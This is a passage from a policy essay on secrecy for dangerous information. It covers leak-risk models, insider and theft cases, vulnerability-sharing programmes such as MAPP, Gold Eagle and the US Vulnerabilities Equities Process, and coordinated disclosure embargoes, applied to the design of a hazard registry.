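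L = 1 − e^(−t × φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

N is the number of people who know the secret, p is each person's chance of exposing it in a year, and L is the chance that it has been exposed after t years. With 150 readers and a p of 0.1%, the formula gives 75% after ten years, close to the 78% above.

Grimes estimated p from three real secrets:

| Secret | People | Years until exposure | Estimated p |
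|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the date it did. At the lowest of the three rates, up to 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. At the highest rate, the limit would be about 20 people, and at the 0.1% rate invented for the registry, it would be five.

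About five weeks later, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed an error in how the model handled groups that change size. In the original, the chance that a secret had come out could rise for decades and then fall as the people who knew it died, which is impossible because a secret that has come out stays out. The corrected formula adds up the risk over time, so the chance never falls. The main conclusions did not change, since they assumed a group of constant size. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses the corrected formula. A registry would need it too, because its list of readers will grow and shrink.

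Grimes's rates imply that a registry with 150 readers would have between a 0.6% and a 30% chance of a leak in ten years. That range is too wide to plan with, and even its ends are doubtful. Grimes deliberately overcounted the people who knew each secret, to be generous to the conspirators. For the FBI he counted 500 people, roughly its whole forensic staff, though only 28 analysts did the hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal. If only those 28 knew, the chance of any one person leaking in a given year would be about 0.4%, and the registry's chance of a leak in ten years would be 99% instead of 30%.

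All three secrets came out, so the data exclude secrets that were kept. Grimes admits that this could make his rates too high, but thinks that overcounting the people involved more than offsets it. The men who exposed the secrets were also protesting against what they saw as wrongdoing, and a reader of a well-run registry would have less to protest about. But a spy who sells an entry does not announce it, so a model based on public scandals misses that kind of leak.

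Past spying cases give some idea of the risk of leaks. Katherine Herbig, in a 2017 study for the US Defense Department, counted 209 Americans who spied or tried to between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. Millions of Americans hold security clearances, so the known rate is around one in a million per year. But at Los Alamos, where the United States designed the first atomic bombs, historians have identified four Soviet spies among a wartime staff of a few thousand. They did not publicly identify the fourth until 2019. Four spies over two or three years is very roughly 0.05% per person per year, hundreds of times the general rate.

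The difference is probably mostly due to how badly the Soviet Union wanted the secret. The 0.1% figure looks far too pessimistic for an ordinary government file, but it is within a factor of two or so of the closest precedent for a catalogue of future weapons when a hostile state knows the catalogue exists.

### Carelessness and theft

In February 2022 an official at Britain's Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet to people outside the government, thinking it held about 150 rows. It held details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had asked to move to Britain, many of them because they had worked with British forces and feared the Taliban. The ministry found out in August 2023, after somebody posted part of the list on Facebook. The official was not disloyal and had a reason to share some of the data. A log would have recorded an authorised person opening an authorised file. A system that made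 it hard to send the whole file by mistake would have helped.

The most damaging leak of a government's hacking tools is still partly unexplained. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools that belonged to the National Security Agency. The files in the first batch were about three years old, so somebody may have had them for years before the agency knew. Investigators considered a Russian break-in, a careless employee and a disloyal one. They found that a contractor, Harold Martin, had been taking secret files home for about two decades, but prosecutors never charged him with supplying the group.

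In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers released a stolen NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. The NSA had reportedly warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft had issued a patch a month before the release, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals cancelled roughly 19,000 appointments. NotPetya used the same flaw in June, along with other ways of spreading, and caused about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate.

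The patch made this much less harmful than it could have been. That is worrying for a registry, because most of its hazards would have no patch. A thief who held an entry for three years would be the only person who knew about the leak throughout.

### Misuse by an insider

In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

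As part of that evidence, the FBI used genetic analysis to trace the anthrax to a flask in Ivins's charge. Officials said that more than 100 people had had access to it. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source, but did not prove it as firmly as the Justice Department had said, and that nobody could establish the anthrax's origin from the science alone. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI's case also rested on Ivins's working hours, emails and behaviour. The bureau had earlier spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom it later cleared.

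If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of the people the country relied on for protection, and no reasonable check of purpose would have kept him out. If it was wrong, the case shows the danger of investigating a leak when the list of suspects is long. Both possibilities favor a short list of readers, because it's easier to know 15 people well than 100, and easier to clear the innocent ones after a leak.

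The 0.1% figure also covers very different kinds of leak. Misuse must be far rarer than carelessness, because very few people want to kill strangers, but a single case could do more harm than all the other leaks combined. A custodian should therefore estimate misuse separately, even if the estimate is little better than a guess.

### A vetted partner programme

Since 2008 the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given selected security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft products, so that they can prepare defences before attackers learn of the flaws. MAPP resembles a registry's reader list more closely than the other cases do, because its members are outsiders who need the information and sign a confidentiality agreement.

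In 2025 Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked flaws in SharePoint, software that organisations use to share documents. The company notified members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. ProPublica reported that Microsoft's analysis found Chinese hackers exploiting SharePoint as early as 7 July, the day before the first patch, which only partly fixed the problem. By the time Microsoft issued an emergency update on 20 July, there were reports of break-ins at US federal and state agencies, universities and energy companies, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025).

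Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used the information to build the attack. The timing fits, and most of the attack traffic came from China, where about a dozen members were based. But a researcher had broken into SharePoint at a public hacking contest in Berlin that May, so everyone in the field knew that a serious flaw existed and could have looked for it. Microsoft does not seem to have published a conclusion.

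Microsoft limited Chinese companies' access anyway, announcing the change on 20 August, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025). Members in any country that requires companies to report flaws to the government now get a general written description without sample attack code (Paganini, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025). According to Windows Central, the description arrives at the same time as the patch, so these members lose their head start.

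This is a better rule than a ban by nationality because it addresses a specific problem. Even a loyal employee in such a country may have to give the government whatever Microsoft sends, and no confidentiality agreement can override that. A registry should ask on its application form which laws could force a reader to disclose an entry. The rule also hurts honest defenders in China, who can no longer prepare in advance.

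Withholding the sample code may not protect much for long. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. As AI improves, even a vague description of a flaw may be enough to produce an attack.

### Pooling unfixed flaws

MAPP shares information about flaws in one company's products. In 2026 the United States and the European Union each started to collect reports about many companies' products in one place.

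The American version is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House (2026) announced in July under the same executive order as the secret tests for AI models. AI tools are finding software flaws faster than people can fix them, so Gold Eagle is supposed to gather reports of flaws, check them, remove duplicates and get the most urgent fixes to the people who need them. Participation is voluntary, and reports go through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

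Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a central store of unpatched flaws is "a juicy target for adversaries", who could steal from it instead of hacking more than a thousand separate projects and companies. A post by Luta Security recommends strict access control and a plan for a breach. When the government launched Gold Eagle, it had not said how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run the system day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). An official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* said that Gold Eagle was already taking in flaws while its administrators were still creating a way to distribute them without leaks. It would have been safer to create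 a secure way to distribute the flaws before collecting them.

The case for pooling is still good, and Moussouris accepts part of it. She thinks a clearinghouse that removed false and duplicate reports, then sent fixes to everyone affected, would be valuable if the government ran it well. Volunteers who maintain free software are struggling to keep up with reports, and one flaw may affect thousands of products whose makers are unaware of it. The government also knows more than either group about what hostile states are trying to attack. Bob Costello, a former federal cybersecurity official, argues in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that shared information would particularly help towns and small utilities, which cannot afford to find flaws themselves.

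An invented example illustrates the added risk that pooling has to make up for. Suppose 1,000 software projects each have ten unfixed flaws on file and a 2% chance per year of a break-in. Thieves would steal about 200 flaws a year, ten at a time. A pool holding copies of all 10,000 flaws, with the same 2% chance of a break-in, would double the expected number stolen to 400 a year, because the projects would still have their own files. About once in 50 years, thieves would take everything in the pool at once.

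If pooling halves the time it takes to fix a flaw, though, there are only 5,000 unfixed flaws at any moment. The projects then lose about 100 a year and the pool loses an average of 100, so the total is back to 200. If fixes come faster than that, pooling reduces theft overall. Faster fixes also give attackers less time to find the flaws themselves. But one huge theft is probably worse than many small ones with the same total, since defenders could not repair everything at once. A pool also attracts better thieves, so it needs better security than the average project to keep its risk at 2%.

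Pooling future hazards in a registry would not reliably speed up fixes. The registry's entries would accumulate, whereas Gold Eagle's should be replaced constantly. The argument for pooling is therefore weaker for a registry, and depends mainly on whether it helps people compare hazards and find mistakes.

It is too early to tell whether Gold Eagle speeds up fixes. In August Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon team could not afford enough analysts and that, without more funding, reports might wait for weeks or months. A longer backlog would leave more reports for a thief to find. Alex Stamos, another security specialist, saw no need for the government to step in because private groups were already doing the job. By 3 September, the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) described the Treasury as one of several agencies managing the clearinghouse.

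Gold Eagle's legal basis is also insecure, because it relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. A stopgap keeps that protection in place only until 11 December, and banks, utilities and other industries want it extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). In July, a White House official said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law.

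Then in November hackers got into systems at the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. The bureau took systems offline and did not disclose what the hackers might have seen, according to *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Nothing public suggests that the hackers reached Gold Eagle, whose reports go through Carnegie Mellon's platform. But the Treasury houses the programme, so it now has to work harder to persuade companies to send it their unfixed flaws.

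### The European platform

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already using. They report through the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform opened and the duty began on 11 September 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about an attack, often before they have a fix.

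In 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against this deadline. They warned that it would give many government agencies a live database of unfixed flaws, which hackers could steal and intelligence services could misuse. The final law lets the national team that receives a report delay passing it to other countries on security grounds. When the team uses this power, it creates a kind of compartment.

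The European platform is a less tempting target than Gold Eagle in one respect, because at least one attacker already knows about every flaw that manufacturers have to report. A thief would still gain from learning what other attackers know. The law also provides for voluntary reports of flaws that nobody has exploited yet, which would be more useful to a thief. ComplexDiscovery reported in September that ENISA had not built that part, even though its contract for the platform, worth up to €11 million over four years, called for it from the start. The delay is awkward for companies that want to report such flaws, but it gives ENISA time to see how well it can protect the less sensitive reports.

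### Limiting leaks and their damage

The easiest way to limit leaks is to let fewer readers see the most dangerous field, the mechanism. If only six of a compartment's 15 readers need the mechanisms, restricting access to those six cuts the chance that any reader leaks one within ten years from 14% to 6%. The other nine can still check the damage estimates and countermeasures.

The custodian should also count its own technical staff as readers. Suppose five administrators can open all ten compartments and are as likely to leak as anyone else. If every leak exposed everything the leaker could open, the 150 readers would leak an average of 30 entries in ten years, and the five administrators would leak another 10, a quarter of the total. Edward Snowden, who exposed PRISM, had worked as a systems administrator. Encrypting the entries and dividing the keys among institutions would remove most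 of the risk from administrators.

Logs and decoy records help against copying, but much less against someone who simply remembers an entry and describes it later to a friend.

Two-person access has the same limit. If nobody can open or copy a file alone, a thief needs an accomplice, or at least an inattentive colleague. After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA said it would introduce such a rule for its administrators. At the invented rate, the chance that both members of a random pair turn disloyal in the same year is one in a million, but a real thief would choose an accomplice rather than rely on a random pairing. The rule also slows urgent work, so the custodian needs enough people on call.

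People often take files when they change jobs, so the custodian should check readers who leave. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon found that many employees who stole trade secrets did so within about a month of resigning. The custodian should end access the day somebody resigns, review what that person opened recently, and collect any notes. It should also stay in touch with former readers, because they may be the first to hear that somebody is asking about an entry, and they need to know whom to call.

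Even with all this, a registry that runs for decades will probably leak something. The custodian should write a leak plan for each entry when it accepts it, because there will be little time to make decisions after a leak. The plan would name the laboratories, companies and agencies to tell first, and include a draft warning that reveals no more than the leak already has. It would also specify who decides whether to confirm that a leaked document is real, since an attacker would learn from confirmation that the idea is worth pursuing.

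Continued secrecy can be the worst response after a leak. In the earlier model, the expected loss from a leaked entry halves if the custodian quickly tells enough defenders to raise the chance of a ready defence from 20% to 60%. The NSA was right to warn Microsoft, but WannaCry showed that such warnings must also reach the people who have to install the fix.

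## Reviewing what stays secret: the US process for software flaws

The NSA reportedly used the Windows flaw behind WannaCry for more than five years before it told Microsoft. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the formal US procedure for deciding how long to keep such a flaw secret. It is the best-known case of a government reviewing every year whether to keep a dangerous finding secret.

"Equities" here are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The NSA may want to use a flaw in a phone's software to spy on a foreign general, while the Department of Commerce wants American phones to be secure. The process deals with zero-day flaws, which the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. According to *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026), some of these were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the maker.

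The government created the process in 2010 and kept it classified until 2014. Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, said in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that most agencies ignored the process for the first three years. He said that only the NSA was reviewing flaws during that time, and that its reviews were not reaching the National Security Council.

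### How a flaw goes through review

The White House charter *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out the rules. Ten bodies sit on the Equities Review Board: the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, plus the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA and Cyber Command, which carry out hacking operations, are part of Defense, and the FBI is part of Justice. A White House official directs the process, and the NSA provides its secretariat.

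1. **Submission.** An agency that learns of a new flaw describes it to the secretariat, lists the affected products and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. **Notice.** The secretariat tells the other members within one business day and asks whether they have an interest in the flaw.
3. **Discussion.** Interested agencies have five business days to agree or object. If one objects, it has seven business days to look for a compromise with the agency that submitted the flaw.
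4. **Decision.** If they find none, the board decides, by consensus if it can and by a vote if it can't.
5. **Dispute.** An agency that disagrees with the vote can contest it, which sends the question to the National Security Council.
6. **Follow-up.** If the decision is to disclose, the submitting agency tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders every year until the flaw is disclosed, fixed or public.

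The board does not always wait for the yearly review. Zero Day reports that if the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are already using a flaw it has kept, members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it. The board can also stop short of disclosure and instead tell a few selected organisations, limit how agencies may use the flaw, or advise people how to protect themselves without revealing what is wrong.

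### What the agencies weigh

The charter has four groups of criteria:

| Interest | Typical questions |
|---|---|
| Defence | How widely do people use the product? How likely is somebody else to find the flaw, and what could they do with it? Would the maker fix it, and would users install the fix? |
| Intelligence, police and military operations | How useful is the flaw, and against whom? Could agencies get the same result another way? Would disclosure expose their sources or methods? |
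| Business | How would companies react if they learned that the government had known? |
| Foreign relations | How would other governments react? |

The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. This puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants secrecy, which is the reverse of how most classification works. But the charter has no scores or weights, so the members decide by agreement or vote whether an interest is overriding.

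The defensive questions are also very hard to answer. Moussouris of Luta Security, who used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from many of its own flaws. It may know which customers bought a product, but not how many other firms have built the same code into medical devices or cash machines. She doubts that a government board can do better.

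All ten members come from within the government, and by a rough count four have a strong interest in using flaws: Defense, Justice, the CIA and the intelligence director's office. Those four could not win a majority vote alone, but the agency that found a flaw understands it best and probably has more influence than its one vote suggests. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden complained that the public has no idea how often the agencies that hack outvote the ones that defend.

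### Flaws that bypass the board

Some exceptions are harmless. If a government researcher finds a flaw and already plans to report it quickly, the board has nothing to decide. The charter also excludes weaknesses that come from bad settings or misused features.

The exception for outside agreements is much more worrying. Agencies sometimes buy a flaw under a non-disclosure agreement because the seller wants to sell it to other customers. They also sometimes receive one from a foreign government on condition that they keep it to themselves. Zero Day reports that these flaws are exempt from review, although agencies must tell the board's chair about them and tell the other members how many there are.

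An agency can also avoid review by paying for the use of a flaw without learning how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of a gunman who had killed people in San Bernardino, California. It then said that it had not bought the technical details and so had nothing meaningful to send for review. The FBI may have had no other deal available. But as long as such deals avoid review, agencies have a reason to prefer them, and other buyers may already have the same flaws.

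### What 39 disclosures reveal

The first public figures cover the 2023 fiscal year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws the board had kept secret in earlier years. It lists the number that the makers later patched as "unknown", because the intelligence agencies do not collect that figure. It does not give the number of flaws the board decided to keep secret.

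The law calls for such an appendix for every year since 2018. This one was the only one the intelligence office had released when Zero Day wrote about it in early 2025, shortly after Wyden published it. The congressional intelligence committees receive a classified report with more numbers, including how many flaws agencies submitted and how many they exempted. Wyden's office said this was still not enough for proper oversight.

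Two things follow with certainty: the board considered at least 39 flaws that year, and earlier boards had kept at least ten. The government used to claim that it disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed, and the new figures can neither confirm nor refute that. Each row of this table is consistent with them:

| New flaws kept in 2023 (assumed) | Share of new flaws disclosed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 91% |
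| 29 | 50% |
| 261 | 10% |

The ten older flaws are weak evidence of how many new flaws the board disclosed at first review. If the stock of secret flaws stayed the same size, the board must have kept at least ten new ones to replace them. It would then have disclosed at most 29 of 39 new submissions, or 74%, at first review. The 90% claim could still be true if it counts flaws that the board disclosed years later. For example, a board that received 43 new flaws a year, kept 14 and released ten old ones would eventually disclose 39 out of every 43, or 91%. A company might still object if its customers had been exposed for six years before disclosure. But the stock may have been shrinking in 2023, and one year's figures aren't enough to tell.

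Outside estimates of the number of secret flaws are old. In 2016 Jason Healey of Columbia University and his students estimated that there were dozens, far fewer than many people had assumed. The board released a fifth of the secret flaws in the 2023 fiscal year if there were 50 at the start of it, but 1% if there were 1,000.

A count also gives every flaw equal weight. If the government disclosed 38 trivial flaws and kept one that opens every Windows computer, its disclosure rate would be about 97%. The missing patch figures are a problem for the board as well as for the public. Its members have to predict whether a maker will fix a flaw and whether users will install the fix, and they cannot check those predictions unless someone tells them the outcomes.

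### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Keeping a software flaw secret is much safer if nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure that likelihood, and their estimates differed by a factor of about three.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND obtained data on about 200 zero-day flaws and the programs that exploited them, which a private group of researchers had collected between 2002 and 2016. They checked which flaws had since become public. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the collection. The flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years, but a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half.

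Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records instead. They examined more than 4,300 serious flaws in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how often a second person reported a flaw the maker already knew about. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

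Several differences between the studies explain the gap. The flaws in RAND's study came from highly skilled people who were looking for ones that would last and had already turned them into working attacks. The other study covered all serious flaws reported in four products that many researchers were searching, often with similar automated tools and for cash rewards. More people will find an easy flaw in a popular browser than an obscure one that takes an expert weeks to find.

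The studies also counted different events. RAND counted a rediscovery only when the flaw became public, whereas Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to the maker. The duplicate-report method misses rediscoveries that would have happened later if the maker hadn't fixed the flaw first. Neither method detects a hostile state that finds the flaw and keeps it secret, which is the case that should worry the board most. Both rates are therefore probably too low for the board's purposes.

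The figures in the table depend heavily on the rate. They assume that the chance is the same every year. The last row is invented. The final column is for a flaw that would do $100 million of damage if somebody else found it, and it ignores the benefits and risks of disclosure.

| Chance of rediscovery per year | Chance within seven years | Yearly intelligence value needed to justify keeping it |
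|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 34% | $5.7 million |
| 15% | 68% | $15 million |
| 20% | 79% | $20 million |
| 50% | 99% | $50 million |

Both studies describe a time when finding a serious flaw took skilled human labour, which it no longer does. The top row is therefore weaker evidence now than in 2017, when a reasonable person could conclude from it that keeping a few carefully chosen flaws secret was fairly safe.

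### What AI changes

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. In one programme, Anthropic's Glasswing, AI found 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to the July issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. About 90% of those checked were real. Many are the kind an intelligence agency would want to keep secret. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws AI discovers let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's computer.

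Whether AI raises the rate of rediscovery depends on how many flaws there are to find. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws within reach of current methods. If an agency and a rival each find 50 at random, the rival will have found about 5% of the agency's flaws. If AI lets each of them find 500, the rival will have found about half. If AI also brings another 9,000 subtler flaws within reach and each still finds 500, the overlap falls back to about 5%.

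People who point similar models at the same program will tend to find the same flaws first, so the overlap is probably higher than random searching would produce. *Why the 90‑Day Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Is Effectively Dead* (Black & White Path) describes a flaw in a payment system that let customers buy $5,000 items for nothing. The researcher Himanshu Anand was one of eleven people who reported it within six weeks. This is a single anecdote about a flaw that sounds easy to find, but a rate measured in years would not have predicted so many reports so quickly.

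Restricting the best AI models will not limit the discovery of flaws to a few groups either. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* notes that a researcher has already found new flaws with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run without supervision. An agency therefore has to assume that its rivals can search the same software, and that searching it will keep getting cheaper.

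A yearly review is too slow if others rediscover flaws quickly. At RAND's rate, a flaw had a 5.7% chance of rediscovery between one annual review and the next. If someone else found half of all secret flaws within a year, the board would have to reconsider each flaw every month to keep the chance of rediscovery between reviews below 6%. The rule about flaws already being used in attacks would help only when somebody noticed the attack.

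The board could also receive far more submissions. If an agency sent it a list as long as Glasswing's and members spent 15 minutes on each flaw, the review would take about 1,550 hours, or nearly 39 weeks of full-time work. Ten agencies can carefully debate a few dozen flaws a year, but with thousands they would have to decide by category. For instance, they could disclose every flaw in hospital equipment without a meeting and debate only the exceptions.

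In addition, private companies now find many of the flaws, but the process covers only those the government knows about. The 2026 executive order on testing AI models does not fill this gap. It describes how agencies should assess a model's hacking ability but not how to disclose the flaws the model finds (*Policy Pulse*, June 2026).

### Whether to keep any flaws at all

Daniel oversaw the process in the White House, and Healey has studied it for a decade. In September 2026 they argued that the United States should move beyond it, because AI will soon discover a great many flaws and the government must change how it retains them for offensive operations. The security company Rapid7 has also called for an update to the process.

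*Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) reports that five years ago, about ten months passed between the disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack that used it. The gap is now three hours, while organisations take an average of 243 days to install a fix. Healey expects a period like the early 2000s, when worms spread through flaws that nearly every computer shared. In those conditions, a country that keeps a flaw in common software secret endangers itself, and a head start on the patch is worth more than it used to be.

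Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator and formerly the head of the NSA's hacking unit, argued the other side when the charter was published. He defended keeping some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes the passage. A terrorist group or a foreign spy service will not comply with a subpoena, and breaking into its computers may be the only way to learn what it plans. A country that disclosed every flaw it found would lose this source of intelligence while its rivals kept theirs.

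Healey's own figures also support a new argument for secrecy. If attackers need three hours to use a disclosed flaw and organisations need 243 days to fix it, each disclosure exposes many people for a long time. A flaw that nobody else knows about may do less harm if it stays secret until makers have worked through their backlog. Disclosing 39 more flaws in a year with 100,000 would also have little effect overall, unless the 39 were unusually bad.

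The argument for keeping a flaw secret holds only while nobody else finds it, and AI is making it more likely that someone will. Agencies also lose less by disclosing a flaw, because AI makes it easier for them to find a replacement. On balance, the case for disclosing sooner has become stronger, at least for widely used software that can be patched. It is weaker for old equipment that nobody maintains, because disclosure alerts attackers to a flaw that won't be fixed.

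Joyce and Daniel now seem to agree about how AI will affect software. Healey cites Joyce as describing the effect as a great cleansing forest fire that will burn through old software, and Daniel as describing it as a debt coming due. If they are right, most of today's secret flaws will lose their value within a few years whatever the board decides, which is another reason not to take large risks to keep them secret.

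### What a registry could copy

The custodian of a hazard registry could use written criteria much like the defensive ones in the charter, asking who else could find the hazard, how much harm they could do with it, and whether defenders would act on a release. The custodian should also record the reviewers' predictions and check them later. For example, if reviewers released a warning about a wheat disease because they expected seed companies to breed resistant varieties, the custodian should check three years later whether the companies did.

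Defenders should have seats too, including some from outside the government. A vaccine developer or a plant-health inspector knows what a release would make possible, which an official may not. A seat is worth more if its holder can contest decisions, as the charter's members can, because a defender who can only vote may be outvoted every time without anyone having to explain why.

The most useful feature of the US process is probably its rule that decisions to keep a flaw secret must be reviewed periodically. Reviewing all the registry's mechanism fields every year would mean about four a week. That is possible, but a five-year cycle, with earlier reviews when warranted, would use experts' time better. A published paper that comes close to describing the mechanism should trigger an early review. So should a test in which an AI model, running on an isolated computer with only public literature,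 works out the hazard by itself, since an attacker with a similar model could presumably do the same.

The custodian could also measure rediscovery by counting duplicate submissions to the registry, as Herr and colleagues did with reports of software flaws. If contributors who had not seen the registry submitted 20 of its 200 hazards again within a year, the measured rate would be 10% a year. This would overstate the danger from amateurs, because contributors to a registry know more than most attackers, but it would still be better than a guess.

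Exemptions need stricter treatment than they get in the charter. Some contributors will offer an entry on condition that nobody ever releases it, and if the custodian accepts, a review cannot lead to its release. The custodian should refuse such conditions and publish how many entries it reviewed, kept, released and exempted each year. Outsiders could then at least calculate the share of entries in each category, which the American figures do not allow.

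The charter's preference for disclosure should not carry over to the mechanism fields, because few of those hazards would have a patch.

The larger difference is that the American government wants to use what it keeps. Some of the agencies that vote on a flaw can use it themselves, and under the criteria its usefulness counts as a reason for secrecy. In a registry of ways to cause mass harm, that reason should carry no weight. International treaties already ban biological and chemical weapons, but no such ban covers cyberweapons, and military and intelligence agencies would have an obvious interest in the registry's cyber compartment. The registry's rules should forbid anyone to use an entry for attack and give no vote to an agency that might want to. Such agencies may well know which hazards hostile states have already discovered, so the reviewers should hear their evidence but decide without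 them.

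## Secrecy with an end date: embargoes on software flaws

Most software flaws never come before a government board. A researcher finds one, tells the maker privately and keeps quiet until there is a fix. This is called coordinated disclosure, and it usually has five steps:

1. **Private report.** The finder sends the maker a description, often with a program that demonstrates the flaw.
2. **Confirmation.** The maker reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is.
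3. **Repair.** Engineers write a fix and test whether it breaks anything else.
4. **A widening circle.** The maker tells other companies that need time to prepare, on condition that they keep the secret until an agreed date.
5. **Public release.** The fix and a warning come out together. Technical details may follow some weeks later.

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project had a similar confidential repair period for DNA-screening software.

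### Why a deadline helps

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker fixes it in time, the team waits up to another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. Otherwise it publishes after 90 days, although a maker that has nearly finished can get 14 more days. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

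Without a publication deadline, a software maker can save money by waiting to fix a flaw. Suppose the fix costs $200,000, and an attack would cost the maker $500,000 in lost business and its customers far more. If the chance of an attack this year is 10% while the flaw stays secret, waiting costs the maker $50,000 on average, so it will probably wait. If publication would raise that chance to 80%, waiting costs $400,000 on average, and the maker will pay for the fix.

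A fixed rule also saves the finder from arguing over each case with a company that always wants more time. This matters particularly for Project Zero, which could otherwise be accused of treating Google more leniently than its competitors.

By mid-March 2026, Project Zero's public tracker listed fix times for 37 flaws reported in 2025. Makers fixed 24 within 90 days and 33 within 104. The median was 75 days. Fifteen fixes took between 75 and 103 days, which suggests that many companies time their fixes to the deadline. The three slowest, all for a video component in Google's own Pixel phones, took about 200 days.

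A fix from the maker may not protect anyone immediately. Samsung finished one in early October 2025, and the first known delivery to a phone came three weeks later. For 19 of the 37 flaws, the tracker lists the date the first user's device became safe as unknown.

Project Zero began a trial in July 2025 because of this gap. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team announces the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but nothing about the flaw. Companies that build on the product then know to ask for a fix, and the public can see which makers miss the deadline. The team judged that a product's name would not help attackers much. That judgment was reasonable in 2025, but the PHP case below makes it look less safe.

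### Spectre and Meltdown

In June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about design flaws in modern processors, later named Spectre and Meltdown, that could let a program read other programs' data, including passwords. Other researchers found the same flaws independently over the following months. Fixing them meant changing operating systems, browsers and cloud services as well as chips, so Project Zero extended its deadline and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018.

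The embargo ended six days early. Linux developers work in public, so outsiders noticed an unusually large and urgent change to how Linux handles memory. In late December an AMD engineer explained in a public message why AMD's chips did not need the change, which hinted at the cause. The Register, a technology news site, reported the story on 2 January, and the companies published the next day.

The embargo on the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws lasted seven months, but the group told in advance was badly chosen. Intel told some large customers, reportedly including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but did not tell the US government's computer emergency team until the flaws were public. Many smaller cloud companies also found out only then. Despite the long preparation, some of Intel's first updates made computers restart unexpectedly, and Intel had to tell customers to stop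 installing them. Nobody has publicly linked a serious attack during those seven months to the flaws, though such an attack would have left few traces.

### Two flaws in PHP

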